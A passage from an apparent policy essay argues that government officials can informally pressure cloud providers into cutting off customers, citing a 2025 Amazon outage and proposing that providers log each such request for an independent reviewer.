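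Customers also have less freedom to switch providers than it seems. DW's *Outage at Amazon cloud service unit causes major disruption* (2025) reports that Duolingo and Snapchat were among the many services that had trouble when Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025. Railway had spread its systems over two outside clouds and its own machines, and still went down when it lost one of them. Most companies need days or weeks to move to a competitor, and a customer whose data is locked in a suspended account may not be able to move at all. An official who can persuade three or four large providers can therefore do much of what a shutdown law would allow, with less scrutiny.

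Leaving the decision to providers avoids open abuse of state power but does little to prevent hidden abuse. A simple remedy is for the provider to record every government request to cut off a customer, including the official's name and the reason given, and send the record to an independent reviewer within a day. The customer would learn of the request once disclosure no longer endangered an investigation. Writing down a phone request takes about five minutes, and the engineer can do it after isolating the server.
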